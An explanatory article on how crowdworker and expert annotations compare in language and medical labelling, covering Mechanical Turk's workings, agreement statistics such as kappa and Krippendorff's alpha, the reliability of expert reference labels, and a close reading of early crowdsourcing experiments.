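# Crowdworker and expert annotation in language and medical labelling

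## Crowd labels, expert labels and how their agreement is measured

Many machine learning programs learn from examples that people have labelled. A spam filter needs messages marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a program that reads chest X-rays needs X-rays with the disease marked. Adding these labels is called annotation, and the people who do it are called annotators. Developers train a program on some of the labelled examples and test it on others, so wrong labels can harm both the program and the measurement of its accuracy.

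Specialists used to do much of the labelling in language research, at great expense. In 2005 Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and researchers soon tried it for labelling. Since then they have studied how far crowdworkers (people who take such tasks through an open platform, with no specialist training assumed) can replace experts. The answer depends on the task and, more than one might expect, on whom the researchers counted as experts and which statistic they used to measure agreement.

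*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and divides annotation into three kinds. Labelling means identifying or sorting things, such as naming the species of a plant in a photograph. Evaluation means judging something, such as scoring an essay or picking the better of two AI answers. Production means making something new, such as a caption for a video. Projects in very different fields go through much the same stages. A team designs the task and writes guidelines, chooses and trains annotators, collects their labels and checks the quality. It then either repairs the labels or adjudicates, which means settling on a final label where annotators differ. Harvey and colleagues also interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation work, and all ten described the choice of annotators (experts, crowdworkers, an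 AI model or a mixture) as a difficult decision.

### How a Mechanical Turk task worked

Requesters, who could be companies, universities or individual researchers, posted tasks, and workers chose which ones to do. Amazon called each task a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. A requester with 10,000 images to sort would post 10,000 HITs, one for each image.

The settings in Amazon's *HIT attributes* include the price, the time a worker has to finish and the maximum number of workers who may answer the same item. A requester who asks for several workers per item can compare or combine their answers. Requesters can also admit only certain workers, such as those who have passed a short test.

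A worker who accepted a task had a set time, such as five minutes, to submit an answer, or the system offered the task to someone else. The requester then approved or rejected the work. Amazon left this decision entirely to the requester, and the system approved the work automatically if the requester did nothing within 30 days. Approval triggered two payments, the reward to the worker and a fee to Amazon, according to Amazon's *ApproveAssignment*. A rejected worker got nothing for the time spent. Rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, which could shut that person out of later tasks, according to CloudResearch's help page *Rejecting Workers*.

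A requester paid workers a reward for each answer and paid Amazon a fee on top. At the rates in Amazon's *Pricing*, the fee was 20% of the reward, or 40% when ten or more workers answered each item. Labelling 1,000 headlines at 5 cents an answer would therefore have cost 300 dollars with five workers each and 700 dollars with ten. Researchers often paid far less than 5 cents. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, collected 7,000 emotion ratings of news headlines for 2 dollars, in under six hours. Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, put the average wage on the site below 2 dollars an hour and objected that workers had no guarantee of payment even for work done properly.

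Ten answers to an item came from ten accounts, but not necessarily from ten people, since one person could break the rules and hold several accounts. The work was also spread unevenly. Fort and colleagues cite an estimate that the most active fifth of workers did 80% of the tasks, so one busy worker's bad habit could affect labels throughout a dataset.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). By then, AI laboratories had largely moved to specialised vendors that employ vetted experts, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reports. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which as many as 46% of the site's workers used AI models to do their tasks. In comparisons of crowd and expert labels from the last few years, some of the crowd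 labels may therefore come from language models, a problem the early studies don't have.

### Who counts as an expert

Researchers have used the word "expert" for people with quite different qualifications. In work on grammar or word meaning, the expert is usually a linguist or someone linguists have trained at length in one labelling scheme. In translation studies the expert is a professional translator, and in medical studies a physician. Some studies of hate speech have counted activists as experts because they have long practice in recognising it. Quite often the experts are the study's own authors.

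Snow and colleagues used labels published by earlier projects as the expert standard instead of recruiting experts themselves. For the emotion ratings, these labels came from six annotators in a 2007 research competition. For a task on how similar two words are, they came from 38 subjects in a 1991 experiment, who were experts only in a loose sense.

The meaning of a result depends on the kind of expert crowdworkers are compared with. A physician knows things about a disease that a crowdworker will not learn from a one-page instruction sheet. A linguist who has used a labelling scheme for years mainly knows the scheme, and a crowdworker may learn part of it from good examples. Authors who label their own data know what they meant by the guidelines, so a worker who disagrees with them may only have missed something they never wrote down.

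Expert labels usually become the reference labels, or gold standard, which researchers treat as correct when they score everyone else. These labels contain mistakes too. Snow and colleagues found one when nine out of ten workers voted against the expert label. Most teams can't get many expert labels. Seven of the ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that money or time kept them from using experts regularly.

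### The measures

An invented example can illustrate most of the statistics. Two annotators, A and B, read the same 100 hospital notes and mark each one positive if it records a bad reaction to a drug and negative if it doesn't.

| | B: negative | B: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: negative | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: positive | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Here A and B agreed on 85 + 5 of 100 items, or 90%. If A is an expert whose labels are used as the reference, B's accuracy is also 90%, but calling it accuracy assumes that A is right.

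A worker who marked every note negative without reading it would also score 90%. Precision and recall distinguish this worker from B. Precision is the share of the items B marked positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of the real positives that B found. With A as the reference, both are 5 out of 10, or 0.5, for B, while the other worker's recall is zero. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which also comes to 0.5 for B. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers. For example, a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.1 gives an F1 of 0.18, where a plain average would give 0.5. F1 also suits tasks such as marking drug names in running text, where there is no clear count of "negative" items.

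Cohen's kappa deals with the same weakness when neither annotator is the reference. A and B each call 90% of notes negative. If they did so at random, without reading, both would say negative on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the notes and both would say positive on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they would agree 82% of the time by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

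A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The lazy worker gets exactly 0 against A. A negative value means agreement is worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives a case in which 95% of utterances belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so two annotators who agree on 90% of utterances get a value slightly below 0.

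Kappa depends on how common each label is. If annotators A and B had each called half the notes positive and still agreed on 90% of them, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. A low kappa can therefore come from careless annotators or from a rare category, and one can't compare kappas from two datasets without knowing how common each label was.

Statisticians also disagree about how to estimate chance agreement. Cohen based it on how often each annotator used each category. Other coefficients pool these frequencies across annotators or assume that every category is equally likely. On one example with 70% raw agreement, Artstein and Poesio get 0.348, 0.341 and 0.4 from the three methods, respectively. The differences are small there, but the choice of method can determine whether the same data meets a required threshold.

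Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement: α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). In the hospital example, A and B disagree on 10% of the notes. Two labels drawn at random from the pool of all 200 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful in messier cases because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which occur in crowd datasets when each worker labels only some items. It also lets researchers treat some disagreements as worse than others. In an example from Artstein and Poesio with three categories, one of them halfway between the other two, kappa is 0.801 when all disagreements have equal weight, and alpha is 0.816 when disagreements involving the middle category count half.

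For ratings on a numerical scale, many studies report Pearson correlation. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line. Adding a constant to one rater's scores does not change it. Suppose an expert rates three headlines 10, 20 and 30 for anger and a crowdworker rates them 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is 1, but alpha with squared distances is −0.29, because the two ratings of the same headline lie further apart than ratings drawn at random from the pool. The right measure depends on how the ratings will be used. Someone who only wants to rank headlines by anger can use ratings that are all 30 points too high.

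No agreement statistic can show that the labels are true. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event may agree and both be wrong because they share a prejudice.

### What labelling teams check in practice

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers in November and December 2025. Eight checked a sample of labels by hand to see whether it passed the "sniff test", as the paper calls it, but they seldom recorded or published the results. Seven computed agreement between annotators, and only four compared labels with a gold standard. Several said that high agreement doesn't imply correct labels, but they felt they needed a high score for outsiders to accept the work. The group was small and all worked in research roles in North America, so commercial labelling firms may work differently.

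One interviewee described how trying to raise an agreement score can lose information. The team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and interruptions made it hard to agree on where one remark ended. The team therefore labelled longer stretches of text, expecting agreement to rise. A claim made three times in one exchange then counted only once, although a listener would probably give a repeated claim more weight.

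A low agreement score is also hard to interpret, because it can have several causes. Harvey and colleagues list five. The annotator may have ignored the instructions, the instructions may be unclear, the item may not contain the answer, the answer may depend on personal values, or the annotator may be the wrong kind for the job, such as an AI model where the team wanted human preferences. Retraining or removing annotators helps only when the annotators are the problem. Harvey and colleagues cite 2025 research which found that managers often treat all low agreement as worker error and refuse to pay, even when the task was probably the cause.

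One inexpensive check is to give an annotator the same item again some weeks later. An annotator who changes their answer was probably guessing or tired, while one who repeats it holds a settled view. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report such a test.

### Three questions that studies run together

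"Crowd labels are as good as expert labels" can mean that one lay annotator matches one expert, that a group of lay annotators matches one expert, or that a model trained on lay labels does as well as a model trained on expert labels. These three comparisons gave different answers on the 100 headlines for which Snow and colleagues collected emotion ratings.

Snow and colleagues found that a single crowdworker agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Averaged over six emotions, each expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.576 with the average of the other five experts' ratings, while a single crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.417 with the experts'. The gap was small for anger (0.444 for a crowdworker, 0.459 for an expert) and large for surprise (0.201 and 0.464).

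Four crowdworkers together matched one expert. Their averaged ratings correlated at 0.589 with the experts' ratings, and the average of ten workers reached 0.669. Fear was the exception, as even ten workers fell short of a single expert. The comparison is a little lopsided because it sets an average of several workers against one expert. Averaging should help experts too, but the experiment did not test four workers against four experts.

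Snow and colleagues trained a simple word-counting program on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others, using expert ratings as the reference. The program's predictions correlated with the reference at 0.116 when it was trained on one expert's ratings and at 0.135 when it was trained on a single crowd rating per headline, even though individual crowd ratings were worse than expert ones. Snow and colleagues suggest that a set of crowd ratings comes from several people whose biases partly cancel, while one expert's bias affects everything that expert labels. They did not test this hypothesis. Both correlations are very weak, so the result may not hold for a stronger program.

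A yes to one of these questions is thus poor evidence of a yes to the others, and which one matters depends on what the labels are for. A hospital that files the labels in patient records needs each label to be right. A developer who only wants training data can tolerate many scattered mistakes, because a program can often average them out over thousands of examples. But the program will learn mistakes that most workers make in the same way, and if the test labels come from the same crowd, it will score well for repeating them. Snow and colleagues avoided this problem by using expert ratings as the test.

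## How reliable expert labels are

A mistake in the reference labels, like the one Snow and colleagues found, counts against every worker who labelled the item correctly. How often such mistakes occur depends on how consistent each expert is, how much the experts agree with each other, and whether they discussed the hard items before settling on a label.

### The same expert, the same item, twice

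In 2009, programs entered in the Text Analysis Conference, a yearly contest for language programs, wrote 100-word summaries of ten news articles on each of 44 topics. One of eight experts scored each summary from 1 to 10. Some summaries happened to be identical, so the expert for that topic scored the same text twice. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found 226 such pairs. The expert gave both copies the same score for overall quality in only 119 of them. The scores differed by one point in 92 pairs and by two points in 15. Scores for linguistic quality were slightly less consistent, and in seven pairs they differed by three points.

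An exact match on a ten-point scale is a strict test, and 93% of the overall scores were within one point of each other. But one point is a large difference in this contest. Gillick and Liu picked eight programs to cover the whole range of quality, and the average scores of the best and worst were only two points apart.

Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, repeated the check on four years of the contest and looked at each expert separately. In 2011, with about 60 identical pairs per expert, Krippendorff's alpha between an expert's two sets of scores for how well a summary met the request ranged from 0.490 for the least consistent expert to 0.931 for the most consistent. Every expert was more consistent when marking which facts a summary contained than when giving it an overall score, but marking facts hides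 some inconsistency, because an expert can pick different facts and reach the same total.

The experts' slips hardly changed the ranking of the programs. When Owczarzak and colleagues removed all the topics judged by the two least consistent experts, the new rankings still correlated with the old ones at 0.94 or more. Each program's final score was an average over dozens of topics, so most slips cancelled out. Slips mattered more for scores on single summaries, where an automatic scoring program's correlation with the experts' fact scores rose from 0.771 to 0.828 when the researchers left out the least consistent expert, although the program itself had not changed. Slips are therefore a much bigger problem for studies that compare crowd and expert labels item by item than for studies that compare averages.

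Doctors are more consistent when they have a clear rule to apply. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged the same samples on two different days, deciding whether at least 1% of the tumour cells in each carried the protein PD-L1. They gave the same answer in 95.9% of 4,441 repeats, and in 91.4% when the threshold was 50% of cells.

Expert labels are less reliable for borderline diagnoses. Pathologists who reread breast biopsies they had already diagnosed gave the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), according to figures quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a separate study that put agreement among pathologists on atypia at 48%.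 Because the two atypia figures are so close, much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists on these samples may come from each pathologist's own uncertainty.

### One specialist, a majority and a panel

A team can ask several experts and take the majority label, or have them discuss their differences until they agree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues compared these methods on photographs of the retina in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017). Doctors grade retinal damage from diabetes on a five-step scale, from none to the most severe form.

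Three retina specialists first graded 1,813 photographs on their own. They then met to discuss the photographs they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which became the reference. Three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the extra retina training, graded the same photographs but took no part in the discussion. The table shows how well each grader or group identified photographs with moderate or worse damage. Sensitivity is the same as recall, and specificity is the share of the other photographs that the grader correctly rated below moderate.

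| Compared with the panel's consensus | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Each retina specialist alone | 74.4–82.1% | 99.1–99.3% |
| Majority of the three retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Each ophthalmologist alone | 74.9–76.4% | 97.5–99.1% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

A single specialist missed between a fifth and a quarter of the cases that the panel found. A majority vote of the specialists still missed 25 of the 210 cases, and in 22 of those 25 it recorded no damage. Because the panel discussed photographs on which its members disagreed, one specialist had presumably noticed something in each of the 22 that the other two had not. In a discussion, that specialist can point it out to the others, but a majority vote discards the observation.

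Voting is also poor at correcting some of these mistakes. A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the panel. In 69 of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. In 39, the dispute was over whether a mark was real or an artefact. Krause and colleagues note that dust or a flaw in the lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, so graders can repeat the same mistake.

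The panel is also an imperfect standard. The specialists' scores measure agreement with a consensus they helped to write, which gives them an advantage over the ophthalmologists. The panel would normally not have discussed photographs that all three specialists had graded wrongly in the same way. The specialists also found that the official definitions left grey areas between grades, and they agreed on more precise definitions as they went along. Another panel might have drawn the lines elsewhere, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels as a next step.

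### What a flawed reference does to a comparison

Suppose a task has two possible labels, an expert is right on a share *r* of the items, and the crowd's combined label is right on a share *c*. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = c × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

If a crowd is scored against the labels of an expert who is right 90% of the time, a perfect crowd scores 90%. A crowd that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, even though it is more accurate than the expert. Anyone who took the expert's labels as the truth would conclude that this crowd gets one item in seven wrong.

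A crowd's agreement with an expert is best compared with a second expert's agreement with the first. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time would agree on only 82% of items, so a crowd that agrees with an expert on 86% is doing well. The 2009 summary scores had no second expert for comparison, so we can't know what a good score is.

The formula fails if the crowd and the expert make the same mistakes. A crowd that repeated all of the expert's errors would score 100%, higher than a crowd that made no errors.

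The choice of reference labels can also hide real progress. Krause and colleagues trained programs to detect even mild damage, using increasingly sharp photographs. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a program rates a random damaged eye above a random healthy one. Sharper photographs raised the area by less than 0.01 when the reference was the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when it was the panel's consensus. A likely reason is that microaneurysms take up a pixel or less in a coarse photograph. A program that learns to find them in a sharp one is marked wrong whenever two of the three specialists missed them.

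A crowd that "beats an expert" may therefore still do worse than a panel of experts. The majority vote of three general ophthalmologists found 83.8% of the damaged eyes, more than any single retina specialist, though with more false alarms. But it missed 34 of the 210 cases that the specialists found by talking to each other, and it did worse than the specialists' own majority vote. Snow and colleagues' finding that four crowdworkers match one expert is likewise about a single expert, not a panel.

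### Slips and real disagreement

Adding experts helps much more when they disagree because of occasional mistakes, and would agree on a second look, than when they consistently hold different views.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, describe a case that looks like the latter. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated how ill patients were in the same 60 cases, from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Their agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. The researchers trained a separate program on each consultant's ratings and tested how well it reproduced them, reasoning that a program can learn steady habits more easily than erratic ones. Two consultants whose ratings were among the easiest to learn used the scale quite differently,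 with one giving the middle grade to 2 patients and the other to 22.

A program trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants reached an F1 of 0.254 on patients from another dataset, compared with 0.438 for a program trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose labels were easy to learn. But sixty cases is very few, and a consultant's labels may be hard to learn because they weigh the evidence in a subtle way rather than because they are careless.

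The clearest case for real disagreement comes from psychiatry. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience, to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems. After practising the scales together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

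The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from the raters. Researchers usually regard values below 0.40 as poor, and all eight qualities fell below that, ranging from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations, suicide and self-harm and least about replies on ADHD, though the gap was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

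The lowest value, 0.087, was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI system and advised professional help. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said they had given high scores only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

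Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist worked from a coherent view of good care. One gave priority to avoiding harm, another to whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third to cultural context. They doubt that longer discussion would help, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible position and any agreement might only reflect group pressure to conform.

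The ratings on boundaries support this account well, but it is weaker as a general explanation. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession divides, and nobody rated a reply twice, so careless errors may account for some of the gap. Instructions stating whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI might have removed much of the dispute over boundaries, but writing them would have meant choosing between the two positions. The evidence that the strictest psychiatrist was consistent also has a problem. The paper interprets this psychiatrist's high scores on the two harm scales as a sign of seeing more danger, but the printed rubric gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm.

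Averaging would make these scores more reliable, but the psychiatrists would still disagree. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Over all the ratings, reliability was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three, and by the same formula it would reach 0.80 with eleven. But a reliable average can still be a score that no psychiatrist would give. On boundaries, the lenient psychiatrist averaged 3.8 and the strict one 2.1, so a 3 would describe neither opinion.

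Sometimes experts disagree because the item leaves something out. Borgohain and Mariathas studied HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments on whether an answer met a written criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Differences in how lenient they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, so they did not show the large personal differences found among the three psychiatrists. A separate group of physicians had marked which questions lacked information and which involved real medical uncertainty. The judging physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked information, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain.

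Adding missing details to questions would be cheaper than hiring more physicians, but it would fix only a small part of the problem, because missing information explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest is unexplained, partly because 94.1% of cases had only two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. Having physicians grade some cases twice would show how much of it comes from slips.

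Experts can disagree about the right label even when many of them are asked. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* reports how 228 anaesthesiologists graded the fitness for surgery of 20 described patients. For seven of the patients, the most popular grade got less than 55% of the votes. With that many respondents, the disagreement is unlikely to be due to who took part. A crowdworker who gave the most popular grade for one of these patients would still disagree with more than 45% of the anaesthesiologists, so their score would depend on which anaesthesiologist the researchers had hired.

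## The first Mechanical Turk experiments on language tasks

Much of the case for crowd labelling rests on the 2008 experiments by Snow and colleagues, which covered emotion ratings and other tasks. *Supersense and Sensibility* (2021), a paper on labelling prepositions, still cited them as evidence that crowd labels can match or even beat labels from traditional methods. The experiments support that conclusion for the tasks they tested, which Snow and colleagues picked because they expected untrained people to manage them.

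### Five tasks for 25.82 dollars

For all five tasks, Snow and colleagues kept the instructions short, gave an example of each possible answer where they could, and had workers either pick from a list or type a number. Ten workers labelled each item. The whole experiment produced 21,690 labels for $25.82, a little over a tenth of a cent per label.

| Task | Labels | Cost | Hours | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
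|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | 7,000 | $2.00 | 5.9 | correlation 0.669 | 0.576 for one expert |
| Word similarity | 300 | $0.20 | 0.2 | correlation 0.952 | 0.958 for ten people in an earlier study |
| Textual entailment | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.3 | 89.7% correct | experts agreed on 91% and 96% |
| Order of events | 4,620 | $13.86 | 39.9 | 94% correct | no expert figure for this version |
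| Word sense | 1,770 | $1.76 | 8.6 | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

Workers rated the similarity of 30 word pairs from 0 to 10. The pairs ranged from near-synonyms, such as "boy" and "lad", to unrelated words, such as "noon" and "string". The workers finished within 11 minutes. The reference ratings came from the subjects of an earlier experiment, so the high correlation with them mostly means that two groups of English speakers judge these words similarly.

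Workers judged 800 pairs of sentences for textual entailment, or whether one sentence follows from the other. "Oil prices drop" follows from "Crude Oil Prices Slump", but not from a report that the government plans to raise oil prices. Snow and colleagues had a figure for how well experts agreed only for this task and the emotion ratings. For entailment, the majority vote of ten workers came close to the experts but did not match them. Giving more weight to workers who did well on items with known answers raised accuracy by about four points on average.

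In the event-ordering task, workers saw two verbs from a text, such as "blew" and "saw" in a witness's account of a plane explosion, and said which event came first. In the word-sense task, they read 177 passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the head of a country other than the United States, or the US president.

The crowd's majority differed from the reference on only one of the 177 passages, where nine of the ten workers rejected a mistaken expert label. The passage began with the Egyptian president saying he would visit Libya, but the reference label was "head of a company". Correcting it brought the crowd's score to 100%. Lopsided votes against reference labels are therefore an easy way to find labels that may need correcting, at least where ordinary readers know the answer. On questions that need special knowledge, nine out of ten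 workers could make the same mistake.

### A closer look at the emotion ratings

Matching one expert took four workers on average, but the number varied widely between emotions. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, ten workers reached 0.689, below the single expert's 0.711. Snow and colleagues used the average to estimate cost. At 3,500 ratings per dollar and four worker ratings per expert rating, a dollar bought the equivalent of 875 expert ratings. For surprise, at nine worker ratings per expert rating, a dollar bought the equivalent of 389.

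They also reported that adding the crowd's ratings to the experts' made a better reference. In their table, an expert's average agreement with the other raters rises from 0.576 to 0.603 when those raters include crowdworkers. But the mean of the six emotion scores behind the 0.603 is 0.580. Two of the table's averages seem to have been swapped, and the real gain is close to zero. Agreement rose for anger, disgust and sadness and fell slightly for the other three emotions.

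Snow and colleagues were surprised that the word-counting program did better on average when trained on crowd ratings than on expert ratings, though it did not do better on every measure. The program gave each word the average score of the training headlines that contained it, then scored a new headline by averaging over its words. The seven measures were six emotions and valence, which is how positive or negative a headline is. With one crowd rating per headline, the crowd-trained version beat the expert-trained version on five of the seven, although on surprise the two were effectively tied (0.061 against 0.060). It needed two crowd ratings per headline to do better on valence, and on joy even ten were not enough.

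Snow and colleagues' explanation, that the biases of several workers partly cancel, can only apply to biases that depend on a headline's content, such as seeing anger in every political headline. An expert who rated every headline ten points too high would not affect the program's score, because the score is a correlation. Snow and colleagues had ratings from six experts, so they could have tested the explanation by training the program on a mixture, with ratings from different experts for different headlines. If the explanation is right, this program should do better than the average program trained on a single expert's ratings.

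### How easy were the tasks?

The project that supplied the event labels used fourteen possible relations between events, such as one event happening during another, and covered nouns as well as verbs. Experts on that project agreed with each other 77% of the time. Snow and colleagues kept only the verb pairs that the experts had labelled "strictly before" or "strictly after", and asked workers to choose between the two. This removed the overlapping and nested events, which are probably the ones experts find difficult. A worker who guessed would be right about half the time. The crowd's 94% is a good score on this simpler task, but it isn't comparable to the experts' 77%.

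The word-sense test covered a single word with three quite distinct meanings, and a computer program already got 98% of such passages right, which left little for a crowd to add. In *New Insights from Coarse Word Sense Disambiguation in the Crowd*, Kapelner, Kaliannan and colleagues (2012) repeated the test on 1,000 passages covering 89 words, using broad sense definitions from the same source and again having ten workers label each passage. A single worker was right 73.4% of the time, and the most popular of the ten answers was right 85.7% of the time. The people who wrote the definitions had designed them so that experts would agree on 90%.

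The word "president" is close to the best case. In Kapelner and colleagues' data, each additional sense to choose from lowered a worker's accuracy by about three points, and nouns were about eight points easier than verbs, other things being equal. Common words were harder than rare ones, possibly because their meanings overlap more. Accuracy was about three points higher for each extra rephrasing of the meaning in the correct definition, so some of the difficulty may have come from how the definitions were written. But Kapelner and colleagues point out that definitions with many rephrasings may just describe broader senses, which are easier to recognise.

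### Words with finer distinctions

*Anveshan* (Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010) contains the most cited result against Snow and colleagues. It used WordNet, a large database of English words that separates meanings much more finely than Snow and colleagues did. WordNet's first three senses of "long" cover length in time, length in space, and height, as in "a long gaunt man". Five or six trained annotators labelled 100 sentences for each of ten words, which had 9.5 senses on average. For three adjectives, Bhardwaj and colleagues also collected labels from 14 or 15 crowdworkers and compared agreement within each group.

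| Word | Senses available | Alpha, trained annotators | Alpha, crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 9 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| fair | 10 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| quiet | 6 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For "long", the trained annotators used only four of the nine senses, while the crowdworkers used all nine. Bhardwaj and colleagues then looked for smaller groups of crowdworkers who agreed as well as the trained annotators, but found none for "long" or "quiet". For "fair", one group of five reached an agreement of 0.61. However, 14 workers can form 2,002 groups of five, and the best of so many would look good partly by luck.

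Fort and colleagues wrote in 2011 that these results contradict those of Snow and colleagues, and attributed the difference to difficulty, because the words here had 9.5 senses on average, against three in the earlier work. That is only partly right. The 9.5 is an average over all ten words, and the three that crowdworkers labelled averaged 8.3. The number of senses also explains little within this project. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues (2010) found that agreement among the trained annotators did not follow the number of senses. "Quiet" had the fewest senses of the three adjectives but the lowest agreement among both trained annotators and crowdworkers. Ten words are too few to rule out the effect that Kapelner and colleagues measured over 89 words, but how clearly the senses differ probably matters as well.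 For the verb "say", for example, one trained annotator favoured the sense "expressing words" and another favoured "report or maintain", and both could easily fit the same sentence.

The two studies also measured different things. Snow and colleagues combined ten labels and checked the result against a reference. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often individual workers agreed with each other, but workers who often disagree can still produce an accurate combined label. If half of the workers picked the right one of nine senses and the rest scattered evenly over the other eight, two workers would agree on fewer than three sentences in ten. Yet the right sense would nearly always be the most popular answer among 14 workers.

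In *Multiplicity and word sense* (Passonneau, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2012), the same research group later used a statistical method to infer the correct sense from various mixtures of trained and untrained annotators' labels. They found tentative support for the idea that success depends on the quality of the set of labels, whatever the number of annotators or their training. Jurgens (2013), in *Embracing Ambiguity*, describes the crowd's combined labels from this project as good, though not as good as the trained annotators'. The conflict with Snow and colleagues is therefore smaller than Fort and colleagues suggest, although a single crowdworker's label for a word like "quiet" is still of very little use.

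### The objection to the price

Fort and colleagues also worried about how cheap labels would affect research funding. They argued that if researchers keep announcing that they can label anything for a hundred dollars, funding agencies will come to expect it. They predicted that projects promising 10 or 100 times more data for the same money would win grants, and that teams needing trained annotators would struggle to get funded. They gave no example of a project that had lost funding this way.

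Fort and colleagues took their argument about quality from economics. A buyer who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will offer a low price for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling. In the same way, they argued, a requester who can't tell careful workers from cheats offers everyone low pay, the careful workers leave, and the labels get worse. They thought Mechanical Turk already had many cheats, who answered at random or used robots.

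Kapelner and colleagues saw little sign of this a year later, even though they paid one cent per answer. Among the workers who had labelled enough passages to judge, they found only one who might have been answering at random. But half of their 595 workers had labelled four passages or fewer, so most could not be judged. By 2023, researchers were documenting a decline in the quality of work on Mechanical Turk. Fort and colleagues' argument could explain the decline, but so could workers handing their tasks to AI models.

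### Asking the question differently

The poor results on fine distinctions may reflect the question as much as the workers. *Supersense and Sensibility* suggests a related possible reason why crowd projects have mostly avoided prepositions and other function words. Their meanings are abstract, and untrained people's intuitions about them are hard to use without changing the task considerably.

Jurgens tried a different task for labelling word senses. In an earlier project, three annotators working under controlled conditions had taken eight words, with 50 sentences for each, and rated from 1 to 5 how well every WordNet sense of the word fitted each sentence. Nearly every sentence had more than one fitting sense. A task that allows only one answer therefore creates disagreement between people who understand the sentence in the same way.

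Jurgens gave crowdworkers the same sentences in three formats:

- **Scale.** Workers rated every sense from 1 to 5, as the three annotators had done.
- **Select, then rate.** Ten workers ticked the senses that applied. Ten workers then rated only the senses with at least three ticks.
- **Best and worst.** Workers saw three or four senses at a time and picked the one that fitted best and the one that fitted worst. A sense's score was the number of times workers picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, converted to the 1-to-5 scale.

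When crowdworkers rated senses on the scale, they agreed with each other less than the three annotators had on six of the eight words. When they chose the best and worst senses, they agreed more than the annotators on five of the seven words tested and almost equally on the other two. Jurgens suggests that comparing senses is easier than building a mental scale of how well each applies.

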